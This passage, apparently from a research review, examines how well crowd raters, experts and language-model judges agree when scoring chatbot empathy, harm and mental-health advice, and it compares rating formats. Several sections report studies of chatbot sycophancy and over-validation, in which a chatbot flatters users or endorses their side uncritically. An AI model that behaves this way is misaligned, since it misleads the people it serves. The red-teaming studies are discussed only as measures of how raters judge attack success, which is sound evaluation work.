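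In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd rater saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed this way. Some conversations had as many as 11 crowd raters, which gave the crowd more chances for such a disagreement, but the median was three, the same as the number of experts.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give supporters credit for good intentions, and that people who seldom write very empathic messages may not recognise one. A later study, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), makes the second explanation less likely. It found that people often feel empathy without expressing it, yet reliably identify replies that follow expert guidelines as more empathic. Lay people can apparently recognise a clearly better reply, even if they score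 individual replies too high.

### One hour of training

The crowd ratings for EPITOME came from eight freelancers hired through Upwork. They had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice annotations, and the dataset's creators later spot-checked their work. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training crowd raters doesn't close the gap with experts, because even these freelancers agreed with the experts at only 0.51 on whether a reply explored the person's feelings, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.76.

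Results on the other two EPITOME questions don't support that conclusion. The freelancers agreed with the experts' median at 0.70 on warmth and 0.37 on communicating understanding. By the formula above, a fourth expert would have reached about 0.63 and 0.38. So on these two questions the freelancers were about as close to the experts as another expert would have been, although each conversation had only one freelancer's rating, while the other crowd scores were mostly averages.

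Training may not be the reason. No untrained group rated the same conversations, and EPITOME's three-point scale may have been easier to use than the five-point and seven-point scales in the other schemes. Each kappa is also imprecise because it comes from only 50 conversations. The data are too limited to show whether an hour of training works.

### Whose judgement counts?

For the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. They answered six of the nine questions, including whether they felt understood, accepted and cared for. Kumar and colleagues found that the crowd's ratings matched these ratings better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 versus 0.11.

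Raters had to predict how a reply would make a particular person feel, and that person is the best judge of this. So although the experts agreed with each other fairly well, their ratings on these six questions were a poor measure of the person's feelings. The crowd's ratings were better but still weak.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that shared leniency could explain the crowd's success. The people who received the replies mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps out of politeness, and the crowd also scored generously. This would raise weighted kappa even if the two groups disagreed about which replies were better. A correlation would have been a useful check because it ignores leniency.

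The most direct way to learn whether users feel heard is to ask them, and this result suggests that crowd raters are a better substitute for users than experts are. Judging whether a chatbot listens the way counsellors are taught to requires raters who know the method. Neither rating shows whether the reply helped the person. For example, someone who has quarrelled with a friend may feel well understood by a reply that blames the friend for everything.

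In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, a co-author of the paper, calls this over-validation. His examples include telling people they did everything right and treating their feelings as facts. He thinks language models still have to learn from human experts when to confront someone.

### Comfort and agreement

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raters notice when a comforting reply also takes the user's side. GPT-5.6 Luna answered about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

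The researchers scored the replies for nine behaviours in three groups. Soothing covers comfort, calming and reassurance about the person's worth. Reframing means offering another way to see the situation. Endorsing mainly means agreeing with the user about who is to blame or what someone else was thinking, but also includes heightening emotion.

Soothing is easy to confuse with endorsing. In the rubric's examples, "it makes sense that you'd feel frustrated" validates a feeling, while "They clearly don't respect you" presents a guess about another person's motives as fact, though the chatbot has heard only one side of the story. Across all the replies, soothing and endorsing were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so a rater can't tell from a reply's warmth whether it takes the user's side.

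Two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies. On Prolific, 94 American adults scored the same 60 and 30 more, with about three people rating each reply. Each person first said whether a behaviour was present, then rated how strong it was. Two language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, also scored the replies.

| Comparison | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
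|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other, weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One lay rater with another, ICC(2,1) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Average lay rating with average expert rating, weighted kappa | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen with average expert rating, weighted kappa | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude with average expert rating, weighted kappa | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Share of behaviours both experts saw that most lay raters also saw | 86% | 67% | 60% |
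| Share of behaviours neither expert saw that most lay raters also judged absent | 59% | 80% | 86% |

Lay raters again reported empathy that experts did not. The lay majority reported a soothing behaviour in 41% of the cases where neither expert saw one. But lay raters missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsing that both experts found. With so few cases, the 60% detection rate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 42% to 75%.

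The experts had trouble with endorsing too, agreeing at only 0.40 (interval 0.04 to 0.64), so their ratings are an unreliable standard. The detection test partly avoids this problem because it uses only cases where the experts agreed. Those cases were presumably the clearest, so lay raters might well miss more than 40% of endorsements in ordinary use.

The average lay rating correlated with the average expert rating at 0.41, and the two experts agreed with each other at 0.40. These similar figures don't necessarily mean that lay raters were as good as an expert, because the first compares averages and the second compares individuals. The 0.41 is also higher than the lay raters' ICC of 0.08 should allow. With that ICC, the average of three lay ratings would have a reliability of 0.21. The average of the two experts' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.57, so the two averages could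 correlate at no more than 0.34. The interval for the lay raters' ICC extends up to 0.19, and the true value is probably closer to that than to 0.08.

### Equal helpfulness ratings

According to the two language models, friend replies agreed with the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often than therapist replies did, and with the user's moral judgement 7 points more often. They also reframed less. Lay raters nevertheless found the two personas about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference was clearly smaller than half a point, the threshold Chi and colleagues had set in advance for calling the two equivalent.

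Chi and colleagues conclude that evaluation based on users' preferences has a blind spot. It clearly does in one sense, since nobody could have told from the helpfulness scores which persona took the user's side more often. But the result doesn't show that raters are indifferent to endorsement, because the personas' endorsement scores were only about 0.31 standard deviations apart, which is too close to test that. Even if helpfulness had depended only on endorsement, and had a standard deviation of one point, the personas' helpfulness scores would have differed by only about 0.31 points, and Chi and colleagues would still have called them equivalent.

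Comparing replies that clearly endorse with replies that clearly don't would be more informative. Raters might even be right to like some endorsing replies, because people who complain of unfair treatment have sometimes been treated unfairly. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not measure how the replies affected the people who received them.

### Flattery and sycophancy

Endorsement is close to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Lay raters can recognise sycophancy when it is blatant. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed eight statements, such as "Showed excessive flattery", to measure uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. They ran three studies with 877 people from Prolific. In two of the studies, participants read a conversation with a chatbot instructed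 either to flatter the user or to challenge the user's view. On average, they gave the flattering chatbot higher scores for all three traits.

The instructions to flatter and to challenge produced a much greater contrast than Chi and colleagues' friend and therapist, which probably explains most of the difference between the two results. A difference between group averages also doesn't show that two people would agree about the same conversation. Rehani and colleagues had to drop their statements about sincerity and naturalness because they didn't relate consistently to the others. Dictionaries define sycophancy partly by its insincerity, but raters who see only the text have to guess whether a response is sincere.

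Conversations that scored higher for sycophancy also tended to score higher for empathy, so a company that selects replies by lay ratings of empathy could also be selecting for sycophancy. Participants responded differently to different parts of sycophancy. They viewed excited chatbots favourably and obsequious ones unfavourably, while uncritical agreement had mixed associations. Agreement may be the hardest part to penalise through an overall rating, since people at least dislike obsequiousness.

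Other researchers have labelled sycophancy themselves, and their agreement depends heavily on what they ask. For *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three of the authors judged whether 200 responses were sycophantic, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87. When they classified how the model's reasoning had drifted, kappa between pairs of them was only 0.35 to 0.46. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five raters with ties to the author had an average kappa of 0.58 for a yes-or-no verdict on sycophancy, but only 0.21 for scores from 1 to 5.

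Replies about social situations are harder to judge because there is often no correct answer to check them against. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three of the paper's five authors labelled each of 300 replies for whether it suggested that the person asking had done something wrong. They agreed 75.2% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.50 if the two labels were equally common.

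In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three raters, two of them authors, made three separate judgements about sycophancy. Agreement (alpha) was 0.46 on whether the user had given the model a cue to agree with, 0.64 on whether the model had shifted towards the user's position, and 0.72 on whether the response was worse as a result. Agreement was lowest on the cue even though it appears in the user's message, and raters still had to decide what counted as one. The paper calls for further refinement of the criteria.

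Most of these raters had helped to design the study or knew its aims. Crowd raters given the same written definitions would probably agree less.

### Language models as judges

In Chi and colleagues' study, both language models agreed with the experts' average rating much more closely than the lay raters did. By the same reasoning as before, a third expert would agree with the average of the first two with a kappa of about 0.84 for soothing, 0.75 for reframing and 0.47 for endorsing. The models fell short of that level on soothing, came close on reframing, and exceeded it on endorsing, where their kappas were 0.63 and 0.65.

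The result for endorsing is tentative because the experts' own agreement is so uncertain. Chi and colleagues also chose the replies to cover the full range of Qwen's endorsement scores, which favours Qwen, although Claude did just as well. They warn that a language model may share blind spots with the model that wrote the replies.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it makes fewer random errors than they do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), research assistants judged whether a chatbot had raised particular considerations in a conversation. They agreed with each other 72.9% of the time and with a language model 79.0% of the time. The paper shows that both figures would follow if each research assistant was right 84% of the time, the model was right 93% of the time, and their errors were independent. But if the model and the research assistants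 tended to make the same mistakes, a less accurate model could produce the same agreement rates.

In Kumar and colleagues' results, models and crowd raters clearly failed on one attribute, whether a reply dismissed the person's emotions. The experts agreed with each other at 0.49, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the experts at no more than 0.17, whichever prompt the researchers used. The crowd did no better, at 0.12. Newer models have replaced all three, but Chi and colleagues' better results don't show whether the newer models judge dismissiveness more reliably, because it isn't among the nine behaviours they studied. Until someone tests this, a company looking for replies that dismiss people's feelings has reason to ask experts.

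## Can raters agree on what is harmful?

If only one doctor marks the gallstone answer as harmful, that doctor may have noticed an error that the others missed, or may tolerate less risk. The doctors may also have read the rubric differently. For example, the others may have noticed the false sentence about size but taken "harmful" to cover only advice that injures someone directly, not advice that leads a patient to skip an appointment.

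Researchers need more than the votes to tell these three causes apart.

| Why raters disagree | How to find out | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Some missed a harm | Show them the sentence a colleague objected to, with evidence, and see whether they change the score | Correct the score, even if only one rater noticed the harm |
| They read the rubric differently | Ask which features of the response and which words of the rubric led to the score | Rewrite the rubric and test it on new responses |
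| They accept different levels of risk | Give everyone the same estimate of how likely and how serious the harm is, and ask whether it is acceptable | Record the range of views and choose a limit openly |

If raters scored some responses again a few weeks later, researchers could see how much of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent. Researchers seldom collect all the data needed to explain disagreement, so readers usually have to infer the cause from the pattern of scores.

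### Where raters draw the line

Some early harm ratings come from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model produce something harmful. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), four raters judged how successful such attacks had been, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.32. They rated success on a scale, and Fleiss' kappa counts ratings that are close but not identical as disagreement, so 0.32 probably understates how close their ratings were.

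*Anecdoctoring* (2025) shows how one reviewer's conservative scoring can lower agreement. Two human reviewers and a GPT judge scored whether models had gone along with harmful requests. Kappa among the three was 0.962 for an American sample and 0.650 for an Indian one. One reviewer of the Indian sample scored very conservatively, while the other agreed perfectly with the GPT judge. When the researchers moved the cutoff for a successful attack from 4 to 3, kappa rose to 0.985.

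The conservative reviewer evidently saw much the same differences between responses as the other two did but applied a different threshold for harm. If this reviewer had overlooked harms, moving the cutoff would hardly have brought the three into agreement. We can't tell from the scores whether the reviewer read the scale differently or had a different view of what is acceptable. The researchers also chose the new cutoff after seeing the scores, which inflates the 0.985.

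Agreement was high again in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.00, and annotators disagreed about harmful content in 2.5% to 4.7% of cases, depending on the language. They disagreed somewhat more about whether responses were helpful or showed comprehension. Because the models, instructions and coefficients all differ, these results don't show that people have come to agree about harm since 2022.

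Evaluators can also agree on most responses while disagreeing on many of the harmful ones. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated evaluators on 1,040 responses. They were unanimous on 928, nearly all harmless, but the 112 on which they split included 39 of the 48 responses that human labellers had counted as successful attacks. The success rate depended on the cutoff here too. With the same scores from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% if a 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

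### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study of mental-health advice, gives more insight into why raters disagree, because the researchers also interviewed them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 invented messages from users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, drinking and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them.

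Three psychiatrists, called A, B and C, rated all 360 responses on eight factors from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. In a 90-minute calibration session beforehand, they went through the scales, rated practice examples and discussed their differences. Afterwards, each gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | A's average | B's average | C's average |
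|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
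| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

These figures are low for specialists who had practised together. Even the average of all three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of 0.223 for boundaries and 0.556 for active listening, the highest of the eight. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies, and that neither better calibration nor a larger panel would resolve their disagreement.

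### The boundaries scores

The boundaries factor covers how clearly a response states the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%). Rater A gave a 4 to 170 responses, and C gave a 2 to 163 of those.

In the interview, C reported giving high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. C thought the reminder was essential because a chatbot has no way to determine how isolated someone is or whom they could turn to. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy.

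Jafari and colleagues call this a disagreement about values, and C and A clearly have different views of what a chatbot should tell people. But a gap in the rubric, which is in the paper's appendix, may also have contributed. A 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 3 requires a partial disclaimer, and a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role. No score fits a response that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep. C seems to have scored by the wording about disclaimers and A by the rest, so two psychiatrists with identical views about AI could have disagreed in the same way.

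Replacing the factor with three yes-or-no questions would probably remove much of this disagreement. Raters would answer whether the response says that it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help where needed, and whether it offers a diagnosis or a treatment plan. A and C could give the same answers without changing their minds about whether a disclaimer is necessary. The company running the chatbot, rather than the raters, could decide what chatbots ought to do. Jafari and colleagues' claim that settling the matter would force one expert to abandon a clinical philosophy is true only if the raters have to make that decision.

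Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored a response high, the others scored it low. A constant gap between raters can also make alpha negative. If three raters gave every response a 4, a 4 and a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though each rater scored all the responses the same.

The gap also lowers ICC(2,1). The three averages for boundaries have a variance of 0.82. If each psychiatrist's scores had a variance of about 0.4, which roughly fits the published distributions, then ICC(3,1), which ignores differences in leniency, would be about 0.27. That is still poor, but no longer far below the other factors.

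### Which end of the scale is harmful?

The paper contradicts itself about the harm scores. The methods section defines 5 as the best score on every factor. The rubric, which the psychiatrists saw next to each response, likewise gives a 5 for severity when there is no foreseeable harm and a 5 for likelihood when there is no harmful content or the response clearly discourages harmful action. But the results section describes higher scores as more harmful, and cites C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 as evidence that C found the responses the most dangerous as well as the least therapeutic.

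By the rubric, C found the responses the safest. C could in principle have reversed the scale, but that would mean C expected nearly every response to lead to death or irreversible harm.

When the scores are read correctly, C was much harsher than the others only on boundaries and empathy. On the other six factors, C's average score of 4.01 fell between B's 3.82 and A's 4.25. B was the most worried about harm, and said in the interview that a safe but cold response could make someone close the chat and never try again. Perhaps B counted that as harm, while C counted it as a lack of empathy. If so, they may have disagreed more about which factor the problem belonged to than about how bad it was.

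From the interviews, Jafari and colleagues described A as putting safety first, B as focused on engagement and C as focused on cultural context. Nobody could have predicted the harm scores from those descriptions. The interviews also took place after the rating, and the researchers analysed them to explain patterns in the scores. People can explain their choices coherently afterwards without having followed that reasoning at the time.

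### Severity and likelihood

The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914. Jafari and colleagues infer that the psychiatrists judged overall risk and didn't really separate the two. That may be right, but the rubric would produce a high correlation anyway, because a response with nothing harmful in it should get a 5 for both. The averages suggest that many responses were of this kind. Researchers could test whether psychiatrists can separate severity from likelihood by including some responses with a small chance of grave harm and others that are likely to cause trivial harm.

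Raters disagreed slightly more about responses on hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, where mistakes would matter most, than about responses on other topics. For each response, the researchers calculated how far the three scores lay from their average, then took the mean over all eight factors. The result was 0.602 for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. The paper's abstract ranks suicide and self-harm highest, but its table shows a slightly higher figure for hallucinations.

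The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, but it compares two categories from near the ends of a list of ten, which makes a significant result more likely. The list of the most disputed responses is more convincing because seven of the top ten were about suicide or self-harm, although those two categories made up only a fifth of the dataset.

### Could the psychiatrists have agreed?

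ICCs for harm can be low even when psychiatrists give similar scores, because most responses scored near the safe end and this narrow range lowers the ICC. For the two harm factors, the scores were on average 0.36 to 0.55 points from their mean, depending on the model. Scores of 5, 5 and 4 would give 0.44. So in a typical disagreement, one psychiatrist differed from the others by about one point, often the difference between "no foreseeable harm" and a minor omission. To find out whether psychiatrists agree on which responses are dangerous, researchers would have to include a larger number of dangerous responses.

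The study also had only one psychiatrist for each clinical philosophy, so it can't show whether they disagreed because of their philosophies or because of other differences between them. A larger panel could test whether psychiatrists who share a philosophy agree with each other more than with those who don't, as they should if philosophy is the cause. No one rated the same response twice, so some of the apparent disagreement could be individual raters' inconsistency.

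The psychiatrists also had only one calibration session, which is a weak test of whether calibration can improve agreement. The summarization experts in *SummEval* agreed much better after discussing their largest disagreements. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that more calibration might help, but they object that longer discussion might only produce conformity. That worry is fair, and researchers could test it by having the psychiatrists rate new responses independently after a second session. If agreement held up, the psychiatrists would at least have learned a common standard.

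Some of the disagreement would probably remain. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, so more knowledge can't settle every disagreement about which response is risky. B noted that there is no objective test for a good response, and that each rater has to imagine the user and may imagine someone different. This may explain why HealthBench's physicians disagreed more about incomplete questions. A fuller description of the user could reduce that part of the disagreement, even among raters with different clinical philosophies.

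### Does it matter who the raters are?

Raters' backgrounds may also affect how much risk they accept. To study this, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of ratings per conversation in *DICES Dataset*. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers across age groups and racial or ethnic groups, and had them all judge the same 350 conversations. In each, a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". The researchers discarded 19 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

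The remaining 104 raters disagreed a great deal. About 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Agreement also differed between groups, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular label, a measure that doesn't correct for chance agreement. Both measures describe agreement within a group, so neither shows whether one group sees more harm than another.

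Jafari and colleagues cite DICES as evidence that demographic factors systematically predict disagreement about safety. Aroyo and colleagues more cautiously report that some demographic factors matter more than others, and say they can't yet separate sincere differences of belief from careless rating, poor task design or unclear conversations.

Their method of removing careless raters shows how hard it is to identify them. A rater who gives every response the same label may not be reading, but C gave 92% of responses the same score for boundaries and could explain exactly why.

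A trust and safety expert also labeled each DICES conversation, and five other experts checked the labels. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. If the experts considered about half the conversations unsafe, as the sampling plan suggests, the crowd's majority rated about 60% of those safe.

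Some crowd raters probably missed these harms. Half of the ratings took no more than two minutes, or about seven seconds per question, including the time to read the conversation. But the experts also write the rating guidelines, so they know what the company means by an endorsement or a controversial topic, and a lay rater might see nothing unsafe in either. Majority voting adds to the gap, since a conversation counts as safe even if 45 of the 104 raters object. Researchers could check how many of the differences concern company policy, because the experts recorded a reason for each label and the crowd answered each question separately.

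### Individuals and groups

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 Americans use their own values to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot, on a scale from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a question about trafficking children). The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests. Raters saw the requests without responses, so their ratings may not carry over to what chatbots write.

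People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model allowed traits to interact, compared with 27.3% for the content of the request. Balancing a panel by age, sex and politics may make it fairer, but knowing someone's group helps very little in predicting how they will rate a request.

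Knowing the person's earlier ratings helps more. When GPT-4.1 had no examples, its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 26.3 points. Showing it the group's average ratings for 100 other requests reduced the error only to 25.4, while showing it the person's own ratings reduced it to 19.6. So individuals differ consistently across requests, which careless clicking wouldn't produce. Some of that consistency may be habit, though, since a person who never rates above 70 is easier to predict from past ratings whatever their values are.

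Studies of generated images also distinguish harm to the rater from harm to other people. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked raters to score each separately from 0 to 4. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher scores than men for both, and raters overall agreed more about harm to others (unit quality score 0.658) than about harm to themselves (0.568). One would expect lower agreement about harm to themselves, since two people can give different scores and both be right. If a question asks only whether something is harmful, each rater has to choose whose harm to consider.

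### What a comment is about and whether it is hostile

Judgements of hate speech in human-written text offer a comparison with those of AI responses. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowd raters judge whether German comments on political parties' TikTok videos were anti-immigrant. In a pilot, ten raters answered this as a single question and agreed only slightly (Fleiss' kappa = 0.175). They seemed to disagree about when criticism of a policy became an attack on a group.

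In the main study, raters first said whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, then whether it portrayed them negatively. Alpha was 0.57 to 0.59 for the first question and 0.43 to 0.49 for the second. The final label required a "yes" to both, and its alpha was almost the same as for the second question alone, so nearly all the disagreement about the label came from that question. For example, all six raters agreed that a comment saying the AfD party was against criminal Ukrainians referred to immigrants, but they split four to two on whether it was negative.

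The new questions don't explain all of the improvement since the pilot. The main study had different raters, and Hakimi and colleagues dropped two of the original eight after a qualification test, one of them for agreeing too little with the others. If few comments were hostile, that low prevalence may also partly explain the lower alpha for negative portrayal. Still, the result resembles the psychiatrists' boundaries scores. People can usually agree on what a text mentions, but they have more trouble agreeing when they must also decide how bad it is.

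One rater labelled 37% of comments anti-immigrant in the main phase, compared with 16% to 29% for the others. This rater's figure was about 40 percentage points above the others' on comments about welfare and economic competition, but about the same on comments cheering for the AfD. A rater who was simply stricter should have been stricter on both, so a single correction for strictness wouldn't have fixed the difference. This rater seems instead to have had a different idea of what counts as hostility. The pattern doesn't show whether that idea came from the instructions or from the rater's politics, which Hakimi and colleagues didn't ask about.

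### Averaging the scores or keeping them all

Averaging works well when raters make independent errors, and Hakimi and colleagues found some evidence to support it. An expert who hadn't seen the crowd's labels rated 120 of the comments and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73). The expert's average kappa with individual raters was 0.65, compared with 0.47 between raters. The expert's sample contained more hostile comments than the full set, which may explain part of that difference. But if the raters had mostly been expressing incompatible values, an outsider would have had no particular reason to agree with the majority.

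The expert's agreement was 96.3% where the crowd had been unanimous and 71.8% where it had split. A single label is least trustworthy in the split cases, and a dataset that stores only the majority vote doesn't show which cases those are.

Averaging raters' scores can also teach a model a standard that none of them holds. Psychiatrist A gave one response a 4 for boundaries because A thought the chatbot had made its role clear enough. Psychiatrist C gave it a 2 because C thought the chatbot had given no disclaimer. Their average was 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer from a chatbot that is still mildly over-directive.

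Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on preferences favoured one response about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed, even if the training data included every rater's vote. They also trained models to predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single value. These models were better at telling divided cases from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

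Keeping every score is useful only if there are enough of them. Suppose 30% of people would object to a response. In a group of three raters, none would object 34% of the time, one would object 44% of the time, and two or more would object 22% of the time, so three votes give a poor estimate of how divided people are. With 104 raters, as in DICES, the estimate would usually fall within about 9 percentage points of the truth. Most projects can't afford that many raters for every response, but they could use them for a sample of borderline ones.

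The full set of scores also includes raters' mistakes. If one of three doctors objects to the gallstone answer because of the false sentence, recording that a third of doctors object would treat a factual error as a matter of opinion. The other two should see the evidence and rate the answer again. Jafari and colleagues suggest using strong disagreement as a signal that a response needs human review. This makes sense whatever the cause of the disagreement, because the reviewer can find out whether someone missed a harm, misread the rubric or accepts more risk.

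If raters disagree about how much risk is acceptable, a developer still has to allow or block the response. The scores can show that 30% of people would object, but someone has to decide whether that is too many. Using a majority vote is also a decision about this, because it sets the limit at half.

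## Does the form of the question change the ratings?

The three psychiatrists might have agreed far more about boundaries if they had answered a few yes-or-no questions instead of rating them on one scale. Researchers can ask about almost any attribute in several ways, and each way makes some mistakes less likely and others more likely.

### Five ways to ask about accuracy

The table shows five ways to ask about the accuracy of the gallstone answer. In the third and fourth, the rater also sees other chatbots' answers to the same message.

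| Question | What the rater must keep in mind | Errors it reduces | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate is this answer, from 1 to 5? | The whole answer, what each point means, and the scores given to earlier answers | Loss of detail about how bad a problem is | Leniency, a habit of choosing the middle of the scale, drift over time |
| Does this answer contain a false statement? | One definition of "false" | Disagreement about neighbouring points on a scale | Different thresholds, and no record of how serious the error is |
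| Which of these two answers is more accurate? | Both answers | Leniency and drift | Arbitrary choices between equally accurate answers |
| Which of these four is the most accurate, and which the least? | All four answers | Leniency and drift, with fewer questions than comparing every pair | The same arbitrary choices, and more reading |
| Highlight each false statement and say how serious it is. | Every sentence, and the definition of each level of seriousness | Scores that rest on a general impression | Disagreement about seriousness and about where one error ends and the next begins |

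None of these formats gives raters knowledge they lack, so the choice of format matters mainly once someone has noticed the error. For example, if a rater highlights the sentence about size, a gastroenterologist can check the objection in seconds.

A yes-or-no question doesn't remove differences in strictness, because raters still need a threshold. One may call "you can safely leave it alone" false, while another considers it incomplete. Comparisons remove the effect of leniency, but a developer who learns that the gallstone answer beat another still doesn't know whether either is safe to send. HelpSteer2's raters still used a scale but scored two responses in sequence, which provides some of the benefit of a comparison.

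### The best and worst of four

Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 comparisons. With best–worst scaling, raters see sets of four and choose the best and worst in each, and researchers usually need only 150 to 200 sets for 100 items. Each answer settles five of the six pairs in the set. If A is best and D is worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown, as *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which raters chose it as best, minus the share in which they chose it as worst. A response that appears eight times and is chosen as best three times and worst once scores 0.25.

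In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared best–worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Crowd raters in the United States judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. The researchers collected about 64,000 annotations in each format, counting a best–worst judgment of four terms as one annotation. They repeatedly split the annotations into random halves, scored each term from each half, and correlated the scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations.

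The same raters also scored 180 terms twice on the rating scale, minutes to days apart. The second rating differed from the first in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points, and changes were more common after longer gaps. This shows how much one person's ratings can vary, but there is no matching figure for best–worst choices.

Comparing the methods by number of annotations favours best–worst scaling, because raters read four terms for each annotation. To reach a reliability of 0.95, best–worst scaling needed three annotations per term, so raters read each term 12 times. The rating scale needed ten ratings per term, so raters read each term ten times. By the Spearman–Brown formula, four times as many ratings would have raised the scale's reliability from 0.95 to about 0.99, so the extra reading could explain the whole difference between the methods. The extra reading matters little with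 single words, which are quick to read. With chatbot responses several paragraphs long, reading is much of the work, and the effort saved by collecting fewer annotations could disappear.

For 83 positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best–worst scaling and only 0.17 with the scale. The extra reading doesn't explain this gap, since four times as many ratings would have raised 0.17 only to about 0.45. Perhaps people find it hard to give such a phrase a number but can easily see that it is more positive than "terrible" and less positive than "wonderful". Kiritchenko and Mohammad could test only reliability, since nobody knows the true scores.

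Best–worst scaling suits attributes that every response has to some degree, such as warmth, but works badly for rare faults. If 10% of responses contain a factual error, about 66% of random sets of four contain none (0.9⁴), yet raters must still pick a least accurate response from each of those sets.

### Yes-or-no labels for chatbot behaviour

The most direct comparison of formats on chatbots, *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), is now several years old. It introduced ABC-Eval, in which raters mark whether each chatbot message shows particular behaviours, such as contradicting itself or getting a fact wrong. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, with about 15 chatbot messages per conversation. Experienced annotators from a data company then judged the conversations in four ways. They answered yes or no to 16 labels for each message, rated each message from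 1 to 5 on eight attributes, rated each whole conversation on the same eight, and compared pairs of conversations on those attributes.

A second annotator judged 100 of the conversations. Agreement, measured by alpha, was higher for most yes-or-no labels than for most ratings and comparisons. It was about the same for ratings as for comparisons, much as in HelpSteer2 before selection.

Part of the higher agreement with the yes-or-no format could come from annotators being better prepared. Before using the labels, they worked through three practice conversations with corrections and explanations, and those who made too many mistakes on the third couldn't continue. The paper describes no such training or screening for the ratings and comparisons. The labels also came with written definitions and examples.

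Finch and colleagues also tested how well each format distinguished the chatbots. The four chatbots form six pairs, and the table shows how many of those pairs differed statistically significantly on each measure (p < 0.05).

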